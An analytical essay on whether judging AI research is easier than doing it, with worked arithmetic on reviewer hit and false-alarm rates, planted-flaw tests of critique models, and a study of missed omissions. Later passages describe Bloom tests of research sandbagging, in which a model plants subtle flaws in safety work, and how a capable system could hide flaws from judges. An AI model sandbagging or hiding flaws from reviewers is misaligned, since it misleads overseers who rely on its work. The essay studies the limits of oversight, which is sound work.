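Both sides of the debate over whether evaluation is easier than generation have cited cryptography. Recognising a good encryption system seems easier than designing one, but cryptographers first spent decades learning which attacks to look for. They still can't prove that AES, a widely trusted standard, is secure. A quick evaluation may depend on knowledge that took a field a long time to acquire, and alignment researchers have had less time to acquire it.

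The time available for review also matters. Fooling the reviewer is probably easier than doing good work if the review is short, but good work may become the easier option if informed critics have a long time to look for holes. Leike's plan to give human reviewers AI assistants is meant to move reviews toward the second case.

A further objection is that people who say they can judge a paper in a couple of hours may be thinking of bad papers they rightly rejected, which doesn't show that they can tell a fair paper from an excellent one. Suppose a reviewer ranks 100 papers, of which 60 are bad, 30 fair and 10 excellent. The reviewer recognises every bad paper but orders the other 40 at random. On average, this reviewer would correctly order 94% of pairs of papers from different groups, but would include only 2.5 of the excellent papers in the top ten.

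Even recognising bad papers can take years. Psychologists built on many findings that had passed review but later failed to replicate. Evaluation can still be easier than research in such a field, but the threshold claim is true only if it is easier by enough to make oversight work. How much is enough depends on the use. A developer exploring many ideas in parallel can tolerate pursuing some bad ones and rejecting some good ones, but accepting a bad safety method that the developer will rely on could do great harm.

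### Planting a flaw

Researchers can avoid relying on human verdicts by putting a known flaw into a piece of work and checking whether the judge finds it. OpenAI researchers used this approach with critique models, which point out problems for a human reviewer. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues included summaries that people had written to be misleading. In 2024, the CriticGPT project used code with bugs that people had inserted.

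The test also has to include work without planted flaws. Suppose researchers take 100 sound reports and plant one flaw in a copy of each. A judge that flags 70 of the flawed copies and 20 of the originals has a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. The 50-point difference measures how well it distinguishes flawed reports from sound ones. A judge that flagged every report would have a hit rate of 100% but a difference of zero.

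Suppose the judge reviews 1,000 new reports, 100 of them flawed, and performs equally well. It catches 70 flawed reports and wrongly flags 180 sound ones, so 28% of its flags are right. Of the 750 reports it passes, 30 are flawed, so the share of flawed reports falls from 10% before review to 4% among those that pass.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, ran a recent test of this kind on answer keys rather than research. Some keys included a wrong answer, and others lacked a right one. With false alarms on clean keys subtracted, the models detected 30% of the wrong additions but only 9% of the omissions, and the margin of error for omissions included zero. The paper also states that models caught additions six to seven times as often as omissions. The ratio between these two rates is closer to three, though it could be much larger because the omission rate is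 so uncertain.

A reviewer can see a wrong answer on the page, but has to think of a missing one independently to notice its absence. Research papers can have both kinds of flaw, such as a false statement or a missing control experiment. If omissions are also harder to notice in research papers, a judge could do well at finding planted false statements and still miss the absence of a necessary control.

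Chen and colleagues also compared judging with writing the answer key. In one task, models received a list of words and a rule, such as containing a double letter. They either judged each word separately or listed all the words that fit. As model size rose from 3B to 72B parameters, the F1 score rose from 0.60 to 0.77 for judging and from 0.26 to 0.48 for listing, which still left a gap of 0.29 at the largest size.

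This supports the verification asymmetry for that task, but an overseer may need both abilities, because someone has to decide what a sound safety experiment must include before a judge can check the items one by one. Reasoning cut the gap for GPT-5.1 on the rule-based task from 0.26 to 0.01. It helped less reliably when models had to write tests for code from a description, where it cut the gap for a Claude Opus model from 0.27 to 0.10 but left GPT-5.1's gap unchanged.

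Gupta and colleagues tested Bloom by using system prompts to give Claude models ten quirks, then hiding those prompts from the judge. Bloom's scores separated the altered models from the originals for nine quirks. For the tenth, self-promotion, the researchers read the transcripts and found that the original model promoted itself about as often as the altered one.

One of the nine was research sandbagging, in which a model puts subtle flaws into AI safety research. This is close to the case that worries alignment researchers most, but the judge had a description of the behaviour it was looking for. The test also compares rates between models and doesn't measure how often the judge catches misbehaviour in individual transcripts. If the judge flags 40% of an altered model's transcripts, the model may have misbehaved in only 40% of them, or the judge may have missed some.

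Planted flaws may also be easier to find than flaws a capable system has hidden. People can plant only the kinds of error they already know about, so the test leaves out any others. A flaw added to finished work may clash with the rest of it, while a system that wrote the whole report could have made the rest fit the flaw. If training has rewarded work that passes review, the flaws that remain will tend to be ones reviewers miss.

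Suppose the judge in the earlier example catches only 20% of such flaws, which equals its false-alarm rate. It then passes 800 of the 1,000 reports, and 80 of those are flawed, the same 10% as before the review.
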